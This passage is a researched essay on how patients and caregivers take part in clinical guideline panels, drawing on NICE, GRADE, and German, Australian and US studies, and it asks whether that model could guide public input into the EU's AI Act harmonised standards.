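# Patient and caregiver participation in clinical guidelines as a model for public input into AI safety standards

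## How are clinical guidelines and AI safety standards made?

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for the care of people with a given condition, based on a review of the research evidence and a judgement of benefits and harms. Medical societies, health ministries and public institutes publish guidelines, and clinicians use them alongside their own judgement when deciding whom to screen, what to prescribe or when to operate. A guideline panel discusses the evidence and agrees on the recommendations. Some panels consist only of clinicians and researchers, while others include patients or caregivers, meaning family members and other unpaid people who look after a patient.

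An AI safety standard is a document that specifies how organisations should build, test, monitor or manage AI systems to limit harm. Committees of experts draft these standards, and standards bodies, most of them private, approve them. Critics say the committees have little room for the users, workers and communities affected when an AI system goes wrong.

Clinical guideline panels can include patients and caregivers. Whether this is a workable model for public input into AI safety standards depends on what patients change when they take part and how similar their position is to that of people affected by AI systems.

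### From topic to published guideline

Guideline developers divide the process differently. *Framework for enhancing clinical practice guidelines through continuous patient engagement* (Armstrong, Rueda and colleagues, 2016) lists ten steps, while McMaster University's *GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist* has 18 topics, many of which are interconnected and don't necessarily follow in sequence. *Developing NICE guidelines* (2014, last revised October 2025), a manual from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), describes a fairly typical process.

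The first step is to choose a topic, which at NICE is the job of a prioritisation board. A topic must address a national priority and either a gap in existing guidance or significant, unwarranted variation in practice. Health staff, patients and members of the public can suggest topics on a form, but companies may not use it. Many other developers accept nominations through their websites, though Armstrong and colleagues doubt that this passive route reaches many patients.

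The next step is to form the panel, which NICE calls a committee. It includes specialists and generalists, people who provide or commission services, and often researchers. At least two must be lay members, meaning people who use services, their carers, or members of the public with relevant experience. NICE analysts and economists present the evidence at meetings but cannot vote.

Staff then draft the review questions and refine them with the committee. A question about a treatment has four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For example, in adults who have had a blood clot in the leg (population), does a further year on a blood-thinning drug (intervention), compared with stopping it (comparison), change the number of new clots and serious bleeds (outcomes)? A large guideline may have 15 to 20 such questions.

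Panels that follow GRADE, a method explained below, also rate how much each outcome matters to patients. Armstrong and colleagues consider this task clearly more meaningful when patients take part. If nobody lists fatigue as an outcome, the reviewers will not look for data on it, and the panel cannot weigh it against a gain in survival.

Analysts then search the literature under a written protocol, appraise the studies they find and summarise the results. The committee works through the summaries over two to 15 meetings. It usually decides by informal consensus, with formal votes only in exceptional cases, and the chair has to check that all members endorse each recommendation. When the evidence is missing or too weak, the committee can still make a recommendation based on its own experience, or it can call for research. It can also make no recommendation, but NICE wants committees to do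 this sparingly.

The draft then goes out for comment, for six weeks if the guideline is large and for as little as two if it is a small update. Organisations such as patient charities, professional bodies and drug manufacturers register as stakeholders to comment. NICE must answer each of their comments and publish the answers. It also reads comments from individuals but does not formally respond to them. The committee settles the final wording, and NICE's executives sign it off.

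Guidelines also need updating. Most proposed updates at NICE go back to the prioritisation board, although a drug-safety alert can bypass it. New trials are the obvious reason to revise a guideline, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that a change in public views may be reason enough.

### GRADE and the weighting of outcomes

Moving from evidence to a recommendation involves the most judgement, and more than 100 organisations endorse the GRADE method (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) for this step. A panel first rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The *Brazilian Public Health System protocol for the diagnosis, treatment, and clinical monitoring* of acute ischaemic stroke, for example, defines high certainty as strong confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate. Low certainty means that future studies are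 likely to change that confidence substantially. The panel then decides whether to recommend for or against the treatment, and how strongly. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional (or weak) one when the balance is less clear. Low certainty leads to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances. For decisions about individual patients, the main considerations are the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the panel takes the perspective of a whole population.

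"Values and preferences" here means the relative importance that people place on the health outcomes. An invented example shows how this can determine whether a treatment has a net benefit. Suppose good trials have established with high certainty that when 1,000 people take a blood-thinning drug for a year, they have 20 fewer pulmonary embolisms (clots that lodge in the lungs) and 16 more major bleeds. If an embolism counts as one unit of harm and a bleed as *w* units, the net benefit per 1,000 people is 20 − 16*w*, which is positive if *w* is below 1.25 and negative if it is above.

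| Weight of a bleed (*w*) | Net benefit per 1,000 people | Plausible recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 − 6.4 = 13.6 | For the drug, perhaps strongly |
| 1.0 | 20 − 16 = 4 | For the drug, conditionally |
| 1.5 | 20 − 24 = −4 | Against the drug, conditionally |

Three panels could arrive at these three recommendations without disagreeing about a single trial result.

Weights in this range occur in the literature. Zhang, Alonso Coello and colleagues (2017), in *Using patient values and preferences to inform the importance of health outcomes*, describe work on 22 guidelines, with 226 recommendations, for Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Health. For the guideline on blood-thinning drugs, they gathered published utilities, which are scores for a state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. A non-fatal pulmonary embolism scored 0.63, and a major bleed scored from 0.44 to 0.84.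 The loss from full health is therefore 0.37 for the embolism and 0.16 to 0.56 for the bleed, which makes a bleed roughly 0.4 to 1.5 times as bad. The Saudi review rated the two about equally bad, and a bleed inside the skull two to three times worse than either. Under GRADE, wide variation in values typically leads to a conditional recommendation, even when the trials are good.

Guideline panels need to know how much each outcome matters to patients, and research often cannot tell them. Zhang and colleagues found few studies of what Saudi patients valued, so they also asked panel members, inviting the clinicians among them to reflect on what they had learned from their own patients. They concede that this information was unsystematic and potentially biased, but it still influenced recommendations. One panel judged that women aged 30 to 40 with a breast lump would probably prefer ultrasound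 to mammography, which can be more painful. The panel made a strong recommendation because of this judgement and ultrasound's better diagnostic accuracy, although the certainty of the evidence was very low.

Some guideline developers don't turn values into weights on outcomes. Zhang and colleagues noted that NICE did not do so in its 2012 manual. But NICE accepts that "evidence alone cannot determine the content of a recommendation."

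### From request to harmonised standard

Technical standards come from a different tradition, in which manufacturers agreed on things like screw threads and plug sizes so that their products would fit together. For AI, the European procedure deserves the closest look because it has legal effect. The European Commission described this procedure in reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, opened in September 2025.

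Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), which write harmonised standards in response. The Commission made its request for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, in 2023 and amended it in 2025. The request covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data quality, transparency and human oversight. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standards.

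The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France. These bodies appoint the experts in a committee's working groups, where most of the writing happens. Each national body usually also runs a "mirror" committee, which works out the country's position and sends a delegation to the full committee's meetings. Texts advance by consensus, which in standards work means general agreement with no sustained opposition from an important interest on a point of substance. Consensus does not require unanimity.

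When the working group has a mature draft, the standards body opens a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment on the draft. The committee deals with the comments, and then the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text, with larger countries' votes counting for more. European Commission officials attend meetings as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft the text or vote on it. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the procedure was lawful and the text matches the legislation.

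Finally, the Commission assesses the finished standard against the law and the request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its product as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. When it replied to the Ombudsman, the Commission had not yet published a reference to any harmonised standard for the AI Act.

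Companies can ignore a harmonised standard, but the draft AI Act required any that did so to explain how they would meet its requirements instead (Ho-Dac, 2023, *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*). The presumption of conformity gives companies good reason to follow the standard, and gives the people who write it a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice.

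### Value judgements in a technical text

Standards writers face choices much like the weighting of bleeds against clots, including which harms to count. EU product laws of this kind have traditionally protected health and safety. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Ho-Dac calls this addition unprecedented in this branch of law. Some of those involved think that rights are a matter for the EU's political institutions and don't belong in a technical standard. Ho-Dac disagrees, arguing that a standard for reducing an AI system's risks must address rights violations if they are among those risks.

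The European Commission considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the quality management system that the AI Act requires of companies. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the two systems. International management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still do a poor job of protecting the people its system affects.

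Deciding how much risk may remain also takes judgement. The AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an acceptable level, but it sets no general figure for that level. For example, tests might show that a tool for scoring video job interviews wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants overall, and 12% of those with a speech impairment. The tool would pass a standard that allows an average error rate of 5%, but fail if the same limit applied to every group. More testing would make the two percentages more precise, but it would not show which rule is right.

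According to the European Commission, its checklist for reviewing harmonised standards requires reproducible tests and wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Standards writers can meet these requirements by setting a limit themselves, in which case the committee makes the value judgement. They can also prescribe a procedure and let each company set its own limit, which leaves the judgement to the company. GRADE users are supposed to state the values behind a recommendation, but none of the checklist criteria the Commission describes in its reply requires standards writers to do the same.

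### Consultation, participation and communication

Developers can involve affected people in either process in several ways. The *GIN Public toolkit*, a handbook from the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, groups these by the direction in which information flows. In *consultation*, developers collect information from patients and the public through surveys, interviews, focus groups or comments on a draft. In *participation*, the two sides exchange information, typically with patients sitting on the panel, deliberating with the other members and sharing in the decisions. In *communication*, developers give information to the public, such as through a plain-language version of the guideline or an aid that helps patients choose between treatments.

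Consultation can reach many people, including those who would never join a committee, but it tends to produce an average of individual opinions. Participation allows patients and professionals to change each other's minds. It involves few people, though, and may miss vulnerable groups who find meeting with health professionals intimidating. The Guidelines International Network therefore describes ways to combine the two, and acknowledges that some methods have features of both.

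By these definitions, NICE's lay members participate, while a patient charity that comments on a draft takes part in a consultation. The public enquiry on a European standard is also a consultation, because anyone may comment and the committee decides what to do with the comments. To participate, a trade unionist or consumer advocate needs a place in the working group that writes the text, or in a national committee that helps decide how a country votes.

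## How often are patients and caregivers left out of guideline panels?

Most available counts of patients and caregivers on guideline panels cover a single country or organisation, and they don't all measure the same thing. Some researchers looked for rules that require patient members, while others looked for patient members on the panels. Many of these researchers started from *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a set of standards from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine.

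These standards call for panels that combine methodologists, clinicians and "populations expected to be affected". Each panel should have a current or former patient, and a patient advocate or someone from a patient or consumer organisation. These members should take part at least when the panel writes its questions and reviews the draft. Developers should also help them participate effectively, for instance by training them to appraise evidence.

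The Institute of Medicine wanted patients on panels partly because they know what living with a disease is like, and partly as a check on the professionals. A surgeon, for example, has more reason than a patient to favour an operation that surgeons earn their living from. The standard itself does not name caregivers, though the discussion mentions parents and other caregivers as possible representatives. A panel on dementia could therefore meet the standard without including any family members.

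### American developers' rules

Five years later, Armstrong and Bloom checked whether American developers had adopted the standards, in *Patient involvement in guidelines is poor five years after Institute of Medicine standards* (2017). They read the websites, manuals and guidelines of 101 organisations that either belonged to the North American branch of the Guidelines International Network or had at least two recent guidelines in the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a US database. Eight of the 101 (8%) required patient or public members on their panels. Another 15 sometimes required them or described them as optional. Twenty-four always posted their drafts for public comment, but there was no sign that any organisation posted a version written for lay readers.

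These are counts of organisations and their rules, so a society with 40 guidelines counts the same as one with two, and a panel may include a patient even when no rule requires it. Armstrong and Bloom also treated anything they could not find as absent. They found a manual or its equivalent for only 44 organisations, and no information on methods at all for 13, so the true figure may be higher than 8%, though probably not by much. Even if all eight organisations with a requirement were among the 44 with a manual, they would make up only 18% of that group.

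The only earlier count they knew of was a 2008 survey of 31 developers in various countries, in which 39% reported having patients or members of the public on their panels. That survey relied on developers' own reports, so the lower American figure is not evidence of a decline.

Some American guideline developers doubt the standard on patient and public members. In *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines*, Wolfkiel, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked developers which of the Institute's 20 standards still hold. Only ten of 25 respondents said this one does, the lowest score for any standard, compared with 24 for the standard on transparency. Some who wanted it reviewed may have wanted it strengthened, but several respondents considered it problematic and potentially unrealistic. One thought patients were vital but asked whether they needed to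 appraise evidence. The respondents were volunteers recruited largely through professional networks, and 25 is too few to represent American developers as a whole.

### The German mandate

Germany's association of scientific medical societies (AWMF) keeps a register of guidelines and sorts them into classes. The top class is for guidelines with a representative panel, a systematic review of the evidence and a structured procedure for reaching consensus. In 2012, AWMF made patient representatives mandatory for this class. German guidance had called for patient participation as early as 1997, according to *Patient involvement in clinical practice guidelines is poor after 12 years* (Ollenschlaeger, Wirth and colleagues, 2018).

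Many panels did not comply. In the 2018 study, only 61 of the 105 top-class guidelines (58%) came from groups with a patient member. Pfisterer-Heise, Orduhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the count in *Patient involvement in the development of clinical practice guidelines in Germany* and found that 107 of the 135 top-class guidelines valid on 31 March 2023 (79%) came from such groups. The share of groups in which patients could vote rose from 56% to 73%.

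The mandate does not clearly explain this rise. AWMF introduced it before both counts, and about six years later, 42% of the guidelines still had no patient in the group. Guidelines take a long time to write, so work on some of these may have begun before 2012. But AWMF had also loosened the rule by the time of the second count. Since 2020, it has required developers to represent the patients' perspective through participation wherever possible and otherwise through consultation, which can be as little as a literature search.

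There is also no comparison group and no count from before 2012. Developers may have felt pressure from the 2018 study, which called patient involvement insufficient, or from changing expectations abroad. The two samples differ too, since the 2018 study included earlier versions of only 44 of the 135 guidelines.

However, a change in the mix of acute and chronic conditions cannot explain the rise. In 2023, patients sat on 88% of the groups for chronic conditions (76 of 86) and 61% of those for acute conditions (23 of 38). If these rates had applied in 2018, even a sample of only acute conditions would have reached 61%, slightly more than the 58% that Ollenschlaeger and colleagues found. German developers must have changed how they worked. The mandate probably helped, but we cannot tell how much from the two counts.

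A mandate for patient involvement can go unenforced. Of the 28 groups without a patient member in 2023, one had searched the literature for patients' views. The other 27 had used neither participation nor any consultation method that the researchers counted, yet their guidelines were still in the register's top class. Only three of the 27 mentioned this as a limitation, and none explained it.

The gap between acute and chronic conditions probably has to do with where developers look for patients. Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues suggest that people with acute conditions are less likely to form associations, so panels may not find anyone to ask. Someone with diabetes, for example, may belong to a self-help group for decades, but few people join one after having their appendix out. The nomination data fit this explanation, since self-help groups had nominated patients or relatives for at least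 60 of the 107 guidelines, while just three relied solely on patients with no link to any organisation. Still, Germany has national patient organisations that might have found a suitable person, and most guidelines don't describe their search, so readers can't tell whether the panels asked these organisations.

The categories are also rough. The researchers counted surgery and pain as acute. They counted cancer as chronic, along with any disease that can be either acute or chronic. Cancer guidelines made up almost a fifth of the sample.

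### One or two seats in Australia and England

Australia has similar figures. Synnot, MacPherson and colleagues (2026), in *The Extent and Nature of Lived Experience Engagement in the Development*, reviewed 150 guidelines published between January 2014 and March 2025. They looked for "people with lived experience", a category that includes patients, caregivers, other community members and their representatives. Developers involved at least one such person in 108 guidelines (72%) and put at least one on the panel in 95 (63%).

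A 2014 analysis found involvement in only 14% of Australian guidelines. Involvement has probably increased since then, but the comparison may exaggerate the increase. Synnot and colleagues included only guidelines with a documented search and a standard method for appraising evidence, and they acknowledge that developers who work this carefully may also be more likely to involve patients. They also compare their result with the American 8%, but that is the share of organisations with a rule on involvement. The 11% they cite for guidelines in Latin America is a better comparison.

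In 61 of the 108 guidelines, the developers involved just one person. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which sets standards for guidelines and approves those that meet them, recently raised its minimum from one panel member with lived experience to two. At most 47 of the 150 guidelines would have met the new minimum. Synnot and colleagues would prefer at least four, based on their own professional and personal experience.

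Guideline committees at England's NICE seldom seem to have many more than the required minimum of two lay members. In *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions*, Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues (2026) examined the committee lists of 56 NICE guidelines. The median committee had 15 members, and the median share of lay members was 15%, or about two people. The highest share was 23%, for post-traumatic stress disorder and endometriosis. The lists for sleep apnoea and chronic liver disease had no lay members.

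German groups are larger, averaging 33 members, of whom 1.5 (about one in 22) are patients. Most studies would record such a group simply as having patient participation, the same as a NICE committee with two lay members out of 15.

### Caregivers disappear into the totals

These studies cannot show how often developers leave caregivers out, because guidelines rarely specify whether a representative is a patient or a relative. In the German data, which come closest, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues identified family members in the groups behind 11 of the 135 guidelines. In six of these, family members were the only representatives, so the overall figure for "patient" participation includes groups with no identified patient.

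For another 22 guidelines, the researchers could not tell what kind of representative had taken part. If all of those groups had included a relative, the total would be 33 of 135, or 24%. The share could be higher still, because some of the advocates nominated by patient organisations may also have been relatives, but most German groups probably have no caregiver.

Synnot and colleagues found that family members took part in 16 of the 108 Australian guidelines that involved any patient or caregiver representatives, but 69 did not report what kind of lived experience their representatives had. The possible range for family involvement is therefore too wide to be much use. NICE's membership lists use terms such as "lay member" or "patient or carer representative", and only two of the 56 guidelines, those on dementia and endometriosis, explicitly identified members as having lived experience.

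A guideline panel on contraception can probably do without a caregiver, but one on a childhood disease needs parents because small children cannot take part themselves. Dementia panels also need caregivers, because relatives provide much of the care and patients may lose the ability to speak for themselves. Yet *Do clinical guidelines support person-centred care for women affected by dementia*, a review of 15 dementia guidelines from eight countries, found that only four had involved people with dementia or caregivers. The 15 guidelines date from 2006 to 2020, and current practice may be better.

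Rules for guideline panels often treat patients and caregivers as interchangeable. A German tool for assessing guidelines, published in 2005, asks for patients *or* relatives, so a stroke panel could meet the requirement with only a survivor or only the spouse who helps the survivor wash and dress.

### Missing procedures

Khabsa, Helou and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline organizations' guidance documents paper 4*, checked the manuals and similar documents of 133 guideline organisations to see which groups they engage in each of 23 topics based on the GIN-McMaster checklist. Sixty-four per cent of the organisations engage patient representatives in at least one topic, compared with 95% for healthcare providers. The remaining 36%, or about 48 organisations, don't provide for patient representatives in any topic. The 64% figure is generous, since it would include an organisation that only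 asks patients to review a draft.

Engagement was most common in developing recommendations (96% of organisations) and in peer review (81%). It was rarest in establishing the group's processes (3%) and in training (2%). These percentages count engagement of any group, including clinicians, so the figures for patients alone could be lower. Hardly any manual gives patients a part in deciding how the panel will work or how its members will prepare, so patients who join usually work under procedures that other people designed.

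Two studies, one of German guidelines and one of Australian guidelines, give some idea of the support that patients receive. They found almost the same number of guidelines with patient or caregiver involvement, so the raw counts are easy to compare.

| Guidelines that involved patients or caregivers | Germany (107) | Australia (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Involved only one such person | 55 | 61 |
| Described how developers recruited or selected them | 28 | 93 |
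| Reported training | 1 | 17 |
| Reported payment or expenses | 1 | 60 |

The German training was for the whole group, not specifically for patients, and the only payment was a refund of travel costs. Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues argue that payment matters because people with little money cannot otherwise take part, and because unpaid representatives may turn to funders with a conflict of interest.

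Australian developers may well treat patients better, but they also have different reporting requirements from German developers. The Australian standards require developers to describe how they recruited, involved and supported people with lived experience. The German template for top-class guidelines has no place to describe the selection process. At least one German programme, which produces guidelines on common chronic diseases, trains patients but does not report this in the guidelines, so the true German figure for training is higher than one.

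Lack of advice is not a good excuse for these omissions. *Guidance for engagement in health guideline development*, a review of published guidance, found little advice on how to engage most interested groups, but patients were the exception. Most of the advice concerns the early stages of guideline development, so developers have less guidance on involving patients in the later stages.

### How reporting gaps distort the counts

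Researchers usually count patients by reading the published guidelines, which may not mention the patients who helped write them. In *Patient and Public Involvement Reporting Consistency*, Bryant, Thomas and Sanders (2026) compared 24 guidelines with the manuals of the seven organisations that produced them. The manuals all provide for patient involvement, but five of the guidelines, all from NICE, reported none.

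NICE has one of the longest records of including patients, and it publishes its committee lists on its website. Pretorius and colleagues used those lists and found lay members on nearly every committee. A researcher who relied on the documents that Bryant and colleagues read would have put NICE's rate of participation at zero. Most likely, those documents didn't mention lay members who were on the committees, although Bryant and colleagues could not establish this themselves.

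Omissions like this make participation look rarer than it is, but the choice of sample can make it look more common. The German figures cover only top-class guidelines, and the Australian review left out those without a documented method. Neither study provides a rate for the less rigorous guidelines that clinicians also use. In some specialties the evidence is still anecdotal. In *United European Gastroenterology Journal*, Shiha and Maeda (2026) write, without giving a count, that panels rarely include patients when defining outcomes and making recommendations, and often infer patients' values from clinicians' opinions.

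A recent checklist could make future counts more reliable. *Reporting interest holder engagement in practice guidelines* lists 11 items for developers to report, including whom they engaged and how. If developers used it, researchers could count caregivers separately. The difficulty is getting developers to use it. An older reporting checklist already includes how developers selected their contributors, but that checklist is not mandatory in Germany, where about three-quarters of the guidelines with patient members did not report how developers had chosen them.

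## What changes when patients take part?

Patients on a guideline panel may change the questions it asks, the outcomes it considers, the wording of its text and the recommendations it makes. They may also affect how widely clinicians use the guideline and, eventually, people's health. There is less evidence for the later effects. Researchers have run comparisons for questions, outcomes and recommendations, but the evidence on wording comes mainly from developers' own accounts. The evidence on use comes from one trial that asked professionals about their intentions, and none of the comparisons measured anybody's health.

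Much of the research only describes what guideline developers did. In *Patient and public involvement in the development of clinical practice guidelines*, Bryant, Scott and colleagues (2022) reviewed 47 studies and recorded who took part, how developers recruited them, when they joined and how they gave their views. They left out whether involvement worked because another team had registered a review of that question. Their review therefore shows where patients had a chance to make a difference, but not whether they made one. Of the 42 studies that reported the stage, 26 involved patients in identifying the questions and 18 in reviewing the draft. Only four involved them in finding or reviewing the evidence, and three involved them throughout. Patients who first see the guideline as a draft can still improve its wording, but by then the search for evidence is over.

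### Questions and outcomes

Guideline developers have many stories of patients raising something professionals had missed. In one, focus groups for a guideline on self-harm reported that staff stitched wounds without anaesthetic, a problem absent from the literature. In another, infertile couples named eight issues professionals had not mentioned, such as the lack of support after treatment. These stories are persuasive, but developers are more likely to write up a striking contribution than a meeting where the patient agreed with everyone else.

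*Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development* (Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues, 2018) compares two groups of eight that each spent a day in July 2016 drafting questions for a planned American Academy of Neurology guideline on amyloid PET. Amyloid PET is a brain scan that shows deposits of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. One group was all doctors. The other had four doctors and four lay members: a person with mild cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia), that person's spouse, the spouse of someone with dementia, and an advocate from the Alzheimer's Association. The researchers assigned the doctors to the groups at random and gave everyone the same reading and training.

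The two groups produced largely similar questions. They chose the same three main populations (people with no symptoms, with mild impairment and with dementia) and listed mostly the same benefits and harms. They differed mainly in the outcomes they asked about. For people who did not yet have dementia, the doctors wanted to know whether the scan could correctly predict a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia. The mixed group asked who would develop cognitive impairment within 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 years, and how fast they would decline. The member with mild impairment had told the doctors, "I've got to plan my life based on what you can tell me."

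A review based on the doctors' version might show that the scan is accurate but still leave a patient not knowing whether to expect two good years or ten.

In some respects, though, the doctors' group was more attentive to patients. It wrote a formal question about the consequences of having the scan, including its effect on quality of life, while the mixed group discussed these consequences but left them out of its questions. Only the doctors suggested a tool to help patients decide whether to have the scan.

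Randomisation adds less here than it would in a drug trial because there was only one group on each side. A single unusual doctor could account for any difference, and no statistical test can rule this out. The researchers knew which transcript came from which group, and the participants knew the purpose of the study. Some doctors in the mixed group also argued for the time points. Even so, the outcomes that the group chose are linked fairly directly to what the patient said about planning.

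Armstrong and colleagues conclude that patient involvement is essential to a trustworthy guideline, but their results support the more modest claim that patients added a useful outcome to a list that was otherwise much the same. The Academy already followed most of the Institute of Medicine's standards, so the effect might be larger at an organisation less used to thinking about patients.

### Priorities for improving care

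The best trial of patient involvement in collective decisions was about setting priorities for local health services, not writing a guideline. A regional health authority in Quebec had told its six local health centres to choose priorities for improving chronic disease care from a list of 37 quality indicators. The choices mattered because they went into the centres' financial contracts.

Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014), in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, recruited 83 patients and 89 professionals from the six communities. All the patients attended a one-day meeting and voted for five indicators each. The researchers then chose three communities at random to involve patients in the final decision. In these communities, the professionals saw the patients' votes and spent two days deliberating with five or six of the patients. In the other three,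 the professionals deliberated alone, without seeing the votes.

The main measure was the correlation between the patients' and the professionals' priorities, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose from 0.27 to 0.69 in the communities that involved patients and from 0.18 to 0.19 in the others. The difference between the two changes is 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58), which the researchers report as a 41% increase in agreement.

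Agreement would also rise if patients gave way to the professionals, so it matters what the groups chose. Groups with patients put more emphasis on access to primary care, support for self-care and patients' part in decisions about their treatment, while groups of professionals alone put more on reducing emergency visits and on the technical quality of care for single diseases. Timely appointments were the patients' second-highest priority, but none of the professionals who deliberated alone chose them. But many patients who had wanted to prioritise respect and empathy moved away from this when few professionals supported it. We cannot tell from the trial whether the professionals had persuaded them or worn them down.

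Involving patients cost $9,427 per community, which added 17% to the cost of setting priorities. The groups also took 10% longer to agree. About a third of the extra money went to compensating patients for their time, meals and travel, and more than a quarter went to coordinating recruitment.

Six communities make a small trial, although the effect on priorities was large enough to show up clearly. A bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the result is that the researchers tested consultation (the vote), participation (the deliberation), a day of preparation, an expert moderator and payment all together, so nobody can say which of these produced the effect. Boivin and colleagues contrast this combination with the common practice of putting one or two unprepared patients on a committee chaired by professionals. Most guideline panels that include patients have only one or two, so the trial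 is probably much better evidence of what a well-supported group of patients can achieve than of what happens on a typical panel.

The selection of patients was also imperfect. Twelve of those who voted had only a primary-school education, but none of the 17 who went on to deliberate did, even though the researchers had tried to balance socio-economic conditions.

### Recommendations

The American College of Rheumatology tested whether a panel of patients would make different recommendations than its regular panel when given the same evidence. *When Patients Write the Guidelines* (Fraenkel, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes how ten people with rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints, trained for about eight hours and then voted on 18 treatment questions using GRADE. Two weeks later, the regular panel of nine doctors and two other patients voted on the same questions.

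The all-patient panel declined to vote on two questions because it felt it had too little direct data. On the other 16, it voted in the same direction as the doctor-led panel 13 times, and it chose the same strength of recommendation in ten of those 13. The panels therefore differed on six questions, three in direction and three only in strength.

| Question | All-patient panel | Doctor-led panel |
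|---|---|---|
| One standard drug or two? | One, strongly | One, conditionally |
| Three standard drugs or one, for people new to treatment? (two questions) | Three, conditionally | One, conditionally |
| Tofacitinib, a newer drug, or methotrexate, for people new to treatment? | Tofacitinib | Methotrexate |
| Reduce medication when the disease is under control? (two questions on different drugs) | No, conditionally | No, strongly |

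Fraenkel and colleagues attribute the differences to how the panels valued benefits and harms. This explanation fits the question about tofacitinib. The patients knew that a new drug carried risks, but they wanted its greater benefit and lower risk of stomach and bowel problems, while the doctors were wary of its unknown long-term toxicity. The explanation fits the three-drug questions less well, because the doctors knew that the results of the two strategies converge after two years, and the evidence tables did not mention this. If the patients had known this, they might have voted as the doctors did.

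The patients also noticed that the tables generally covered serious adverse events but left out nausea, light-headedness and general malaise, which can make a drug miserable to take without putting anyone in hospital. The tables left out quality of life too. The patients' advice would have been more useful earlier, when the panel was choosing its outcomes.

The panels agreed on most questions, but they might have agreed less on questions with weaker evidence, which leaves more room for values and personal experience. The organisers used only questions with evidence of moderate or high certainty, fewer than 15% of those the doctor-led panel initially considered. The patients said they needed at least moderate-quality evidence because they had no clinical experience to make up for anything weaker. The ten patients were also all college-educated, and their average age was 38.

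The doctor-led panel already included two patients, so the study compared having many patients with having a few. Those two had little voting power. A recommendation needed at least 70% of the vote, or eight of the 11 votes, so they could block one only if at least two doctors joined them.

The College still uses patient panels. *Clinical Practice Guidelines* describes one of 11 people that reviewed evidence for a 2017 guideline on medication around hip and knee replacements. Patients also still have few votes. According to CreakyJoints, an online community for people with arthritis, the panel for the College's 2021 guideline on rheumatoid arthritis had 13 rheumatologists and two patient representatives. For its 2024 and 2025 lupus guidelines, the College held separate patient panels and gave two of their members seats on each voting panel. *A Qualitative Analysis of Patient Perspectives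 and Preferences in Lupus Management* adds that the chair began each discussion by inviting these two to comment. Speaking first may well give them more influence than their votes do, though the paper does not measure this.

### Wording, use and health

There is hardly any comparative evidence on wording. In the neurology experiment, the lay members helped to write plain-language versions of the questions, while the doctors' group forgot to write any. But the Academy had only recently introduced this step, so the doctors might have forgotten it with patients present too. The rest of the evidence comes from developers' reflections. For example, according to an evaluation of NICE's first guideline groups, patients and carers made the language friendlier, influenced several recommendations, and prompted the inclusion of treatments such as aromatherapy, though this last change was not necessarily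 an improvement.

Supporters of participation also hope that clinicians will be more willing to follow a guideline that patients helped to write. The Quebec trial did not support this. Professionals' intention to use the chosen indicators was high in both groups of communities, with no difference between those where patients had taken part and those where they had not. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that involving patients puts professionals off, but the trial was small enough to miss a modest effect in either direction. Intentions are also weaker evidence than a record of what clinicians did afterwards.

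Boivin and colleagues say they cannot conclude that different priorities lead to different care. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, a systematic review, calls their study the most rigorous it found and notes the same limitation. A proper test of the effect on health would be difficult. Researchers would need two versions of a guideline, one written with patients and one without, and would have to follow the patients of clinicians using each version, probably for years.

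### The US opioid guideline

Widespread use of a guideline does not guarantee that patients benefit. Between 1999 and 2014, more than 165,000 people in the United States died from overdoses related to prescription opioids. In March 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published 12 recommendations for primary care clinicians who prescribe opioids for chronic pain. *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016) stressed that the recommendations were voluntary and did not cover active cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care.

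One recommendation told clinicians to avoid increasing a dose to 90 or more morphine milligram equivalents (a common scale for comparing opioids) per day, or to "carefully justify" doing so. Some doctors and insurers used it to cut the doses of people who already took more, although it was only about raising doses. In *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* (2019), Dowell, Haegerich and Chou describe patients whose prescriptions or insurance cover stopped abruptly, and doctors who dismissed patients from their practices. Others applied the guideline to people with cancer or sickle cell disease. About half of US states passed laws that limited first opioid prescriptions for acute pain to seven days or less.

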